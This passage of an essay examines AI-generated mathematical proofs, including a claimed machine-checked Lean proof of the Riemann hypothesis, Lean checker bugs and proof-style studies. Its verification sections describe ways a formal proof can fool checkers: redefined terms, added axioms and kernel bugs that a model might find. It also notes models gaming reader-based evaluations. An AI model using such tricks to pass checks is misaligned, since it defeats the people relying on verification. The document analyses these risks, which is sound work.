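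About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups over several decades, in some 500 articles. Accounts differ on when they finished and how long the proof is. *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) says they declared it complete in 1981, at between 5,000 and 10,000 pages. The University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives 2004 and around 20,000 pages.

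Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who also responded to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, uses the classification to argue that standards of understanding change and that AI proofs continue that change. He says mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, so building on machine-checked proofs adds to their tools. Moradifam also treats the classification as a partial precedent, since mathematicians rely on it after long communal checking but don't expect anyone to hold the whole proof in mind.

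The classification is a weaker precedent for AI-generated proofs than it seems, because each article had at least one author who could answer a reader's questions about it. Even if no one person understood the whole proof, that understanding was distributed across the community, and Steingart's history emphasizes how much depended on face-to-face contact. When a model produces millions of lines of proof that nobody has read, there may be no one who can answer questions about any part of it.

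Group theorists also didn't treat the original proof as finished. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of mathematicians partway through rewriting it, and the Warwick page calls the new version a unified proof. We would expect this if mathematicians want a proof that people can learn as well as one that establishes the result. They expect the same of proofs written by humans. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) mentions Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture in number theory, which only a handful of people can verify or understand.

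Distributed understanding has weaknesses. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a complete formal proof of the classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents produced it in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project followed the original proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the project uncovered an issue in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and got around it by another route. Thurston had claimed that the community's shared sense of what is valid is much more reliable than formal documents. He was writing when formal proofs on this scale were not feasible, and the claim no longer holds for checking details. He also said that mathematicians can usually repair the gaps they find, which fits this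 case.

The classification therefore differs from an opaque AI proof only in degree. Few people understand any given part of the classification, and their number falls as the original authors retire and die. A community view that treats understanding as all or nothing can't describe this. A better version accounts for how many people understand each part and whether others can still learn from them.

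### What people can do after reading

If mathematics succeeds when people understand it, an evaluation should measure what people can do after reading a model's work. Suppose a model writes a new proof of the theorem about sums of two squares. The evaluators could give it to one group of readers and a textbook proof to another group with similar training, then ask both groups to explain why the theorem holds, identify the key step, and adapt the argument to a² + 2b². Each reader could then teach the proof to someone who had never seen it, and the evaluators could test that person too, because a proof is shareable only if people who learn it can teach it to others.

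Readers would have to do all this without the model's help, or they might be in the position of Weinreich's chess novice. Spoken follow-up questions would also help, though they take a lot of examiners' time. Moradifam suggests them as a way to check that the reasoning students present is their own. Evaluators should report results separately for readers with different backgrounds, because a proof that topologists follow in two minutes may take analysts an hour.

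The scores would measure how well the model's text teaches, which is weak evidence either way about whether the model itself understands the theorem. Goodhart's law also applies, because models trained to raise readers' scores might learn to prepare readers for the test. Later outcomes, such as whether readers use the proof's idea in their own theorems, are harder to manipulate, but evaluators might have to wait years for them.

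## What a machine-checked proof that nobody can follow provides

An opaque proof is one that people know is correct but cannot yet explain. The debate over what such a proof is worth began with the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match.

### The four-color theorem as an experiment

When Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976, they showed that the smallest map needing a fifth color would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed, one arrangement at a time, that none of them can occur in such a map, since otherwise a smaller map would need five colors too. The strategy is easy enough to follow, but the checking is not. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), the checking took a supercomputer more than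 a month, and nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what kind of knowledge mathematics provides. Philosophers traditionally regard mathematical knowledge as a priori, meaning justified by reasoning alone. But our knowledge of this theorem seems to need an extra premise, that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims, and pure reasoning cannot establish that. Tymoczko concluded that we do know the theorem, but only empirically, and that running the program was an experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that this knowledge is empirical but saw nothing new in it, because they thought mathematics had always been partly empirical.

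In 1998 Tyler Burge rejected the extra premise about computers. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning uses it in a new proof without first testing her memory, and her paper will not list the reliability of her memory among its assumptions. Burge calls memory a "rational resource", which people may trust unless they have a reason to doubt it. Eyesight is also a rational resource when someone uses it to read a proof, but a thermometer is not, because relying on one goes beyond reasoning. Burge put Appel and Haken's program in the same class as memory, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster, and they knew what it was doing at every stage. In his view, they inferred the theorem from reasoning the computer carried out for them, and that reasoning included no premise about computers.

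A critic could answer that people have to trust memory, because any test of it would also rely on memory, whereas they can and do test computers by observation. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, reply that these tests only show that the machine can carry out our reasoning, and that the theorem still rests on that reasoning. The dispute is therefore about how to classify the knowledge. Tymoczko and Burge both accept that Appel and Haken knew the theorem was true, and neither position implies that anyone knows why it is true.

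### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Appel and Haken designed their computation, so they knew exactly what it was for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much more opaque, because the mathematician who released it has not mastered large parts of the argument.

Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals 0) are complex numbers with real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, it gives essentially the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

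Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarizes his four-page note announcing it. The argument is based on Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous statement for curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as x³ does at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate multiplicity with a very long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He dates the main steps to between 6 October and 16 November. By his account, he steered the work toward a promising setting and Claude then went far ahead of him. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted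 this repeated, expert-guided work with the results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Alpöge published only Lean code, with no paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand.

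Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to post. The figure spread quickly, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom said it surprised him more than the claim itself. On 24 November Alpöge wrote on X that it was a joke, which he had expected mathematicians to recognize. He apologized and stood by the result, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). The proof's length is recorded in lines and has no meaningful equivalent in pages.

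### What the Lean community certified

The day after the release, the developers of Lean and mathlib announced their "full confidence" that the proof is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They applied four criteria for judging AI-generated Lean code that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had proposed eight days before the release (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

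| Criterion | How the communities tested it | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formal statement is correct | Experts in Lean and number theory read mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | A valid proof of a different theorem |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts, and a result that only the author can reproduce |
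| The code proves that statement | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only mathlib | Hidden changes to the statement or its definitions |
| The proof is valid | Several independently written programs checked the exported proof | Invalid steps, and tricks that exploit a bug in one checker |

Comparing the statements is necessary because code can redefine its terms. If a file defined the zeta function as the function that always equals 1, it would have no zeros, and a one-line proof would establish a statement that looks just like the Riemann hypothesis. An author could also add the hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms behind the theorem, which are just Lean's three standard ones.

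Lean code can also run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious library might interfere with the check. The communities therefore gave their checkers a data-only export of the proof. Sutherland's export is about 62 gigabytes, and one checker accepted all of its nearly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Some of the slower checks were still running when the proof was announced. Maier writes that on 22 November Lean's own kernel was still working through the exported file, though it had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately. Three days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, with a compact edition of only about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran Lean's strictest check on that edition, and all six checkers accepted it.

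### Whether the formal statement means what people think

No checker can tell whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because what they mean is not in the file. A person has to read it. In ordinary notation, mathlib's statement is that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

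The natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and the other trivial zeros. Without it the statement would be false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value for every input, so mathlib assigns one. The third condition ensures that this choice doesn't matter.

Such details are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false in Lean, because a, b and c could all be 0. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed.

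The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is relatively easy to trust. People wrote mathlib's version for general use, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) already describes a formal statement, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's proof. The statement in Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to trust. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind it, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code defined a sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if the code defined one of the families on the list too broadly, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal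 the error.

Alpöge's library also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. The communities certified only the original hypothesis, and the generalized statements came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines those statements clause by clause. Two of them rely on a strict inequality to exclude zeros with real part 0, so replacing "<" with "≤" would make them false.

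Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard finds this in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results from October that come with Lean code. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

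A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model can change an argument while translating it into Lean and still produce a proof that Lean accepts. The paper shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The check then supports the formal theorem but gives readers no further reason to trust the written argument. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof, but it will arise for anyone who writes one later.

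### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. According to the conjecture, if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain complicated definitions. This made it possible to derive a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The Lean team released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

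The false proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker, because the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that independent checkers may not be worthwhile, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura disagrees, because fooling both programs took two separate bugs, and nanoda's had already been fixed in its latest version. He adds that a researcher at OpenAI then used AI to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the search found. This partly answers Paulson, although the evidence comes from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a proof that someone had put forward in earnest.

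The episode also shows the risk of treating checkers' errors as independent. If two checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a given false proof, the chance of both accepting it would be one in a million. But a model that searches for anything the checkers will accept might find flaws they share. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

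Lean also has bugs outside its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean's compiled code extracts part of a piece of text. The company used this bug to produce a very short fake proof of Fermat's theorem. The fake relied on an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so anyone who listed its axioms could spot it. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, which has this bug, but the three axioms that the theorem depends on do not include the extra one.

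By November the communities also had better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. A second checker, con-ron, is con-leche translated into another programming language, in case Lean's compiler is at fault. These guarantees are partly circular, because Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Still, a mistake in the Riemann proof would have had to get past several programs by different authors in different languages, some of them built in response to the July bug. Sutherland put the chance that anything is wrong at "approximately zero", a level of assurance that human referees can't provide for a long proof.

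### A priori knowledge from an opaque system

Burge's defense of Appel and Haken does not directly apply to Claude. Duede and Davey call a program mathematically transparent if its users know what rules it follows and can see how its code carries them out. A neural network's training procedure is transparent in this sense, but the trained network is not. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to recognize which graphs need only four colors and has never made a mistake. If it approved all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases, we would have strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but we would not have a priori knowledge of it, because we could not say what reasoning the network had performed. Burge had said much the same about a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

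An opaque system can still produce something that people can check. In one of Duede and Davey's examples, a language model wrote a program that found a set of 512 points, no three of which add up to zero. The previous record in that setting was 496. Mathematicians verified the set themselves, so they didn't need to know how the model came up with the program to trust the result.

For a proof that is too long for people to check, Duede and Davey propose the following route to a priori knowledge:

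1. The opaque system writes its proof as a series of formal steps.
2. A transparent program checks each step against the permitted rules, as a person would.
3. The program finds no errors, so we know a priori that a correct proof exists.
4. If a correct proof of a theorem exists, the theorem is true, so we know a priori that it is true.

The justification does not depend on trusting Claude. A checker that a model wrote, such as Claude's con-leche, can also be transparent, because transparency depends on whether people can understand the program.

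The July bug makes the argument harder to apply, because Burge allows default trust in a resource only while there is no reason to doubt it, and the bug was such a reason. The communities restored confidence by having dozens of people repeat the compilation on their own machines and by running checkers with different designs, much as laboratories replicate an experiment. This fits Tymoczko's account of mathematics. A defender of Burge can answer that the replications only removed a doubt, and that the justification still comes from the proof.

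Duede and Davey's account fits someone who understands a checker, has run it and has read the formal statement. Most mathematicians have done none of this and believe the theorem because people they trust announced it, so their knowledge rests on testimony. De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to free us from this dependence. Duede's two positions are compatible, since one is about whether an opaque proof can give us knowledge and the other is about what else we should want from it.

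### Knowing that, knowing why and using the result

On the day of the release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months, but people using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. People could read Masullo's argument, but they couldn't rely on it the way they could rely on Alpöge's theorem. Yet Maier observes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof of that theorem from beginning to end.

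Mathematicians don't need to know why the hypothesis is true to use it. Thousands of published results assume it, and they became theorems as soon as it did. It is also equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

e^γ n ln(ln n)

where γ is about 0.577. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is more than the bound of about 19,237. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, which is below its bound of about 39,880. The hypothesis guarantees that no larger number will ever break the rule. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of the equivalence, and the inequality followed without anyone having to understand how either proof works.

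But a number theorist who wants to extend the proof's method to other L-functions, or use it on another problem, has to know what each part contributes. A model might be able to extend the method itself, but then people would have a second theorem whose proof they can't follow.

### The proof under the four views

If understanding means grasping an explanation, the check doesn't establish that the proof contains one, because Lean's kernel accepts valid proofs whether or not they explain anything. Two features suggest that this proof may be explanatory. It extends a pattern of argument that already worked for curves over finite fields, which is the sort of unification Kitcher values. The library also covers Dirichlet L-functions, so the method still works under at least one of the substitutions Steiner would ask about. Lange would ask about the most striking feature of the hypothesis, that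 the nontrivial zeros all lie on the line about which they were already known to be symmetric. A full explanation might show how the proof uses this symmetry. As released, however, the code conveyed no explanation to anyone. Claude's suggestion about theta lifts is better evidence that Claude grasped an explanation than the 17 million lines of code are, because the suggestion identifies a reason for the argument to work.

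On the ability view, the proof is unusually good evidence about its makers. No proof of the hypothesis existed for Claude to memorize, and blind search could not have produced an argument this long, so Alpöge and Claude must have broken the problem into manageable parts between them. But the proof alone doesn't show how they divided this work, or whether Claude could now pick out the few lemmas that matter most and adapt the argument if one of them failed. The proof is less useful to readers. Hamami and Morris would ask them to reconstruct its plan, and the files record which lemmas depend on which but contain no comments on what any lemma is for.

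If understanding requires conscious insight, as some people think, then no file can contain understanding, and the proof is not evidence that Claude had any. Alpöge may well have seen why the parts he proposed should work. The people who ran the checkers became certain of the theorem without that insight.

The proof initially earns the least credit under the community view. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of the release, lists three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were and puts this one last. In Tao's pipeline, the proof had been generated and verified but not written up for people. By Thurston's standard, it had therefore added very little to human understanding, but it gave mathematicians a good reason to start explaining it, because they could spend years studying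 the argument without worrying that it would turn out to be wrong.

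## How opaque proofs are made intelligible

A proof is opaque to particular readers at a particular time, so it need not stay opaque. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd places proofs on a staircase according to how much of each one a person has followed. Proofs that someone understands in full are at the bottom, and certificates that nobody has examined are at the top. Three AI results from the summer and fall of 2026 moved down the staircase within weeks, as people came to understand more of them.

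### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map turns n complex numbers into n others, each given by a polynomial. If a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is invertible near every point, meaning that no two nearby points land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture was that every such map is invertible overall, meaning that no two points land in the same place, however far apart they are.

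On 20 July Alpöge announced a map in three variables that breaks the conjecture:

F(x, y, z) = (p, q, r), where

- p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, F. Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can check the counterexample. The Jacobian determinant of F is always −2, yet F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

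Checking the map doesn't explain where it came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted the next day, Tao wrote that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". The Jacobian determinant of a map of degree 7 in three variables can have 1,330 coefficients, and here all but one are zero. The map itself can have only 360 coefficients, so one would not expect so many cancellations.

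Tao's explanation starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial L = au + bv by a quadratic Q = cu² + duv + ev² gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points can map to the same point.

One can also double L and halve Q without changing their product. To remove this freedom, Tao requires that

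a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q share a factor. Since the resultant is 1 here, the factor in L differs from both factors in Q. A small change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly, so one can still tell which of them belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore invertible near every such pair, though not overall.

The pairs that meet this condition form a four-dimensional space. Tao gets down to three dimensions by also fixing one coefficient of the cubic, with the equation ad + bc = 1. The two equations together seem to describe a complicated curved space, but it turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Writing multiplication in its three coordinates gives F, up to trivial changes of variable. The point (−1/4, 0, 0) corresponds to the cubic

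u²v − v³/4 = v(u − v/2)(u + v/2)

and the three points that F sends there correspond to the three choices of L.

Up to symmetry, there are three ways to cut the four-dimensional space down to three dimensions, and only one of them produces ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but still has no geometric explanation that fully satisfies him. He nevertheless explains much more than *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, which derives from simple properties which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

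It is less clear who deserves credit for the explanation. A geometric account already existed, and Tao tried to retell it with fewer unexplained coincidences and less algebraic geometry. He disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Weinreich objects that Tao's post is therefore a report of AI-generated thoughts. That claim goes beyond what Tao disclosed, though it is consistent with it.

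### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

In August Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of them do. The previous record was 41.6%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On the next attempt, Sumner mostly sent encouragement while Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, two of which developed the key ideas.

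The argument builds on one from 1973. Hugh Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they have multiplicity 1. (The function x has a simple zero at 0, while x² has a zero of multiplicity 2 there.) For a zero of multiplicity m, the quantity 2m − m² is 1 if m = 1 and at most 0 otherwise. Adding it up over the distinct zeros therefore gives at most the number of simple zeros. If there are N zeros up to some height, counted with multiplicity, the values of m add up to N, and Montgomery showed that the values of m² add up to at most about 4N/3. So the number of simple zeros is at least about

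2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

To bound the sum of m², Montgomery had to drop certain terms that he knew were not negative. Zeros off the line could make those terms negative, which is why he needed the hypothesis. Claude instead packed the zeros into a large symmetric matrix. Each zero on the line contributes a piece with one positive eigenvalue, and each pair of zeros off the line contributes a piece with one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Let P be the total from zeros on the line and Q the total from b pairs off it. Then

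rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues and ‖·‖² is the sum of their squares. The rank of P is at most the number of distinct zeros on the line. Claude could also show that tr P + tr Q is about N, that ‖P + Q‖² is about 4N/3, and that tr P + 2b is at most about N. The right-hand side is therefore at least about 4N − 2N − 4N/3, which is again 2N/3. A better choice of test functions raises the proportion to 67.25%.

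The model supplied an explanation as well as a proof. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) has a section headed "The idea", which sets out the three ingredients above for readers with some background. The paper also explains that the method cannot go much further, because no argument of this type could use the same information about the zeros to show that more than about 68.2% of them are simple.

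Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked the proof and condensed it. The note, *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, covers the whole argument in five pages and its plan in one paragraph. Anthropic reports that Claude also revised its own paper within days to make the proof clearer. A later version, Alpöge and Furman's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), outlines the argument in about a page.

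Even after this, Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, found the main mechanism "not immediately transparent". His proof, dated 9 September, replaces the matrices with a single inequality in a Hilbert space, roughly a space in which functions have lengths and angles. He also explains why earlier attempts to do without the hypothesis had stalled. Those attempts weighted each pair of zeros by a function that had to be nonnegative. To cover zeros anywhere off the line, the function's real part would have to be nonnegative on the whole complex plane, and among the functions that could be used, only constants meet this condition. Lamzouri's inequality bounds the sum as a whole, so individual terms can be negative.

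His proof also gives two results that Claude had not stated. At least 88.76% of the zeros are simple or on the line, or both, and the average of the proportion that are simple and the proportion on the line is at least 83.62%. By October, *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) had raised the first figure to just over 88.88%. These results are good evidence that mathematicians could use the ideas as well as follow them.

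Lamzouri thanks other mathematicians for their help and mentions AI only for formal proofs that Axiom's system wrote after he had finished. Claude's written argument was clear enough for experts to use its idea, and Lamzouri found a clearer reason for the result. But his proof is quite different from Claude's, so a reader could understand it, and know why the theorem holds, without understanding Claude's argument. He shows that both proofs lead to the same optimization problem, which is why they produce the same constants.

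Anthropic also published records of how Claude found the result. One of them, *How the one-half result was found*, follows one copy of Claude for three and a half hours as it worked toward an earlier, weaker bound. The copy found that the approach it had been given did not work, then used the same mathematical object for another purpose. Polished proofs leave out this kind of detour. The transcript omits the model's thinking text, however, so it shows more fully what the copy tried than why.

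### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Standard methods take about n² steps for the first problem and n³ for the second. Computer scientists long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, one theorem says that if an algorithm could compute the "edit distance" between two trees in substantially fewer than n³ steps, then an algorithm could also find all shortest paths that fast.

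*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. The algorithm in their version finds triangles in sparse, lopsided graphs.

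The new algorithms themselves have almost no practical value. Even for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², before any overhead. Researchers care much more about whether the idea can lower the exponents further, and whether it applies to the problems that were thought hard because of the old assumptions. The theorem about trees no longer gives a reason to think edit distance is hard, but it doesn't provide a faster algorithm. To look for one, researchers have to know what made the new proof work.

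Most readers first saw this proof after two experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had reworked it, so the model's own version never had to serve as the public explanation. They also strengthened the result, which is better evidence that they understood it than a faithful summary would have been. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) restated the argument again before the end of the month. The model's proof evidently contained more than the theorem needed, as people's first proofs often do.

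### The Riemann proof in early December

All three results were compact enough for a few experts to master within weeks, and important enough that experts wanted to. Results that attract less interest can go unchecked, as some AI proofs of Erdős problems have because nobody has volunteered to check them. Many mathematicians want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is enormous. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Thorne talk about it.

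By then mathematicians knew the general strategy from Alpöge's note, but they could not yet explain why each part of the long chain of theta lifts works. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador reports that mathematicians were still working to understand the proof and had so far seen no new kind of mathematics in it.

Zador compared five formal proofs, two found with AI and three by people, by sorting their steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed fields. If this is right, few people have the background to follow the whole proof, however well someone explains it. But the sorting was automatic and relied largely on file names, and Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician. He also likens the proof to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. A wide spread of fields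 is weak evidence of brute-force search, since broad knowledge would produce the same pattern.

Alpöge credits Claude with the suggestion about theta lifts, so Claude has briefly stated at least one central idea of the proof. It does not seem to have published anything for the Riemann proof like the section "The idea" in its August paper. It has helped Sernau and others shorten the proof. Reading their compact edition at ten seconds a line would take about nine days without a break, and the reader would still have to work out what the lines are for.

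People can sometimes explain a difficult proof much faster than that. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's August work on fluid equations to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. They had used AI in that work, so AI assistance does not by itself make a proof hard to explain. Nobody is known to have explained the main ideas of the Riemann proof that quickly.

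People can read Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the generalized hypothesis, but readers found problems in it, so it was still not an accepted proof in early December. Alpöge's theorem shows that the manuscript's conclusion is true, but it doesn't fix the argument. A repaired version would still be valuable, because it would give mathematicians a second proof of the theorem and an author who could answer their questions.

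### Measuring the style of AI proofs

If AI proofs differ systematically from human ones, readers might learn what to expect from them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

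| | Heath's Euclid | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations in the whole book | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Proofs by a different route from Euclid's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Similarity here is the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, their similarity is 2/4. Different Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Euclid, and the other models showed the same general pattern. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Where Euclid cites a theorem, the models often cite what that theorem depends on, which accounts for roughly half of their extra citations.

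Most of this difference is in the level of detail. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's path but with finer or coarser citations, and another 5% matched his citations exactly. The models also had instructions to list everything they used, while Euclid left many definitions implicit. Li and colleagues found similar patterns with other prompts, however. A bigger limitation is that all the human proofs come from a single book. Without proofs by several modern mathematicians working under the same rules, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to Euclid's own style rather than a general difference between AI and people.

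*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines research mathematics by comparing 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with mathlib. One of its measures is how well proofs reuse repeated arguments. If an argument of 100 steps occurs five times in a proof, writing it out each time takes 500 steps, but proving it once as a lemma and citing it takes little more than 100. Aryal calculated how much reuse could shorten each proof and how much of that reduction its author had achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction and mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55% and 86%.

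Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs also served no useful purpose. Removing them all would make 40% of the proofs smaller, compared with 13% of mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation. Excluding automation, they have no more repetition to remove than mathlib's.

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in editing. Mathlib is a shared library whose contributors write lemmas for others to reuse, whereas each OpenAI project only has to prove its own theorem.

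### Whether a different style means less understanding

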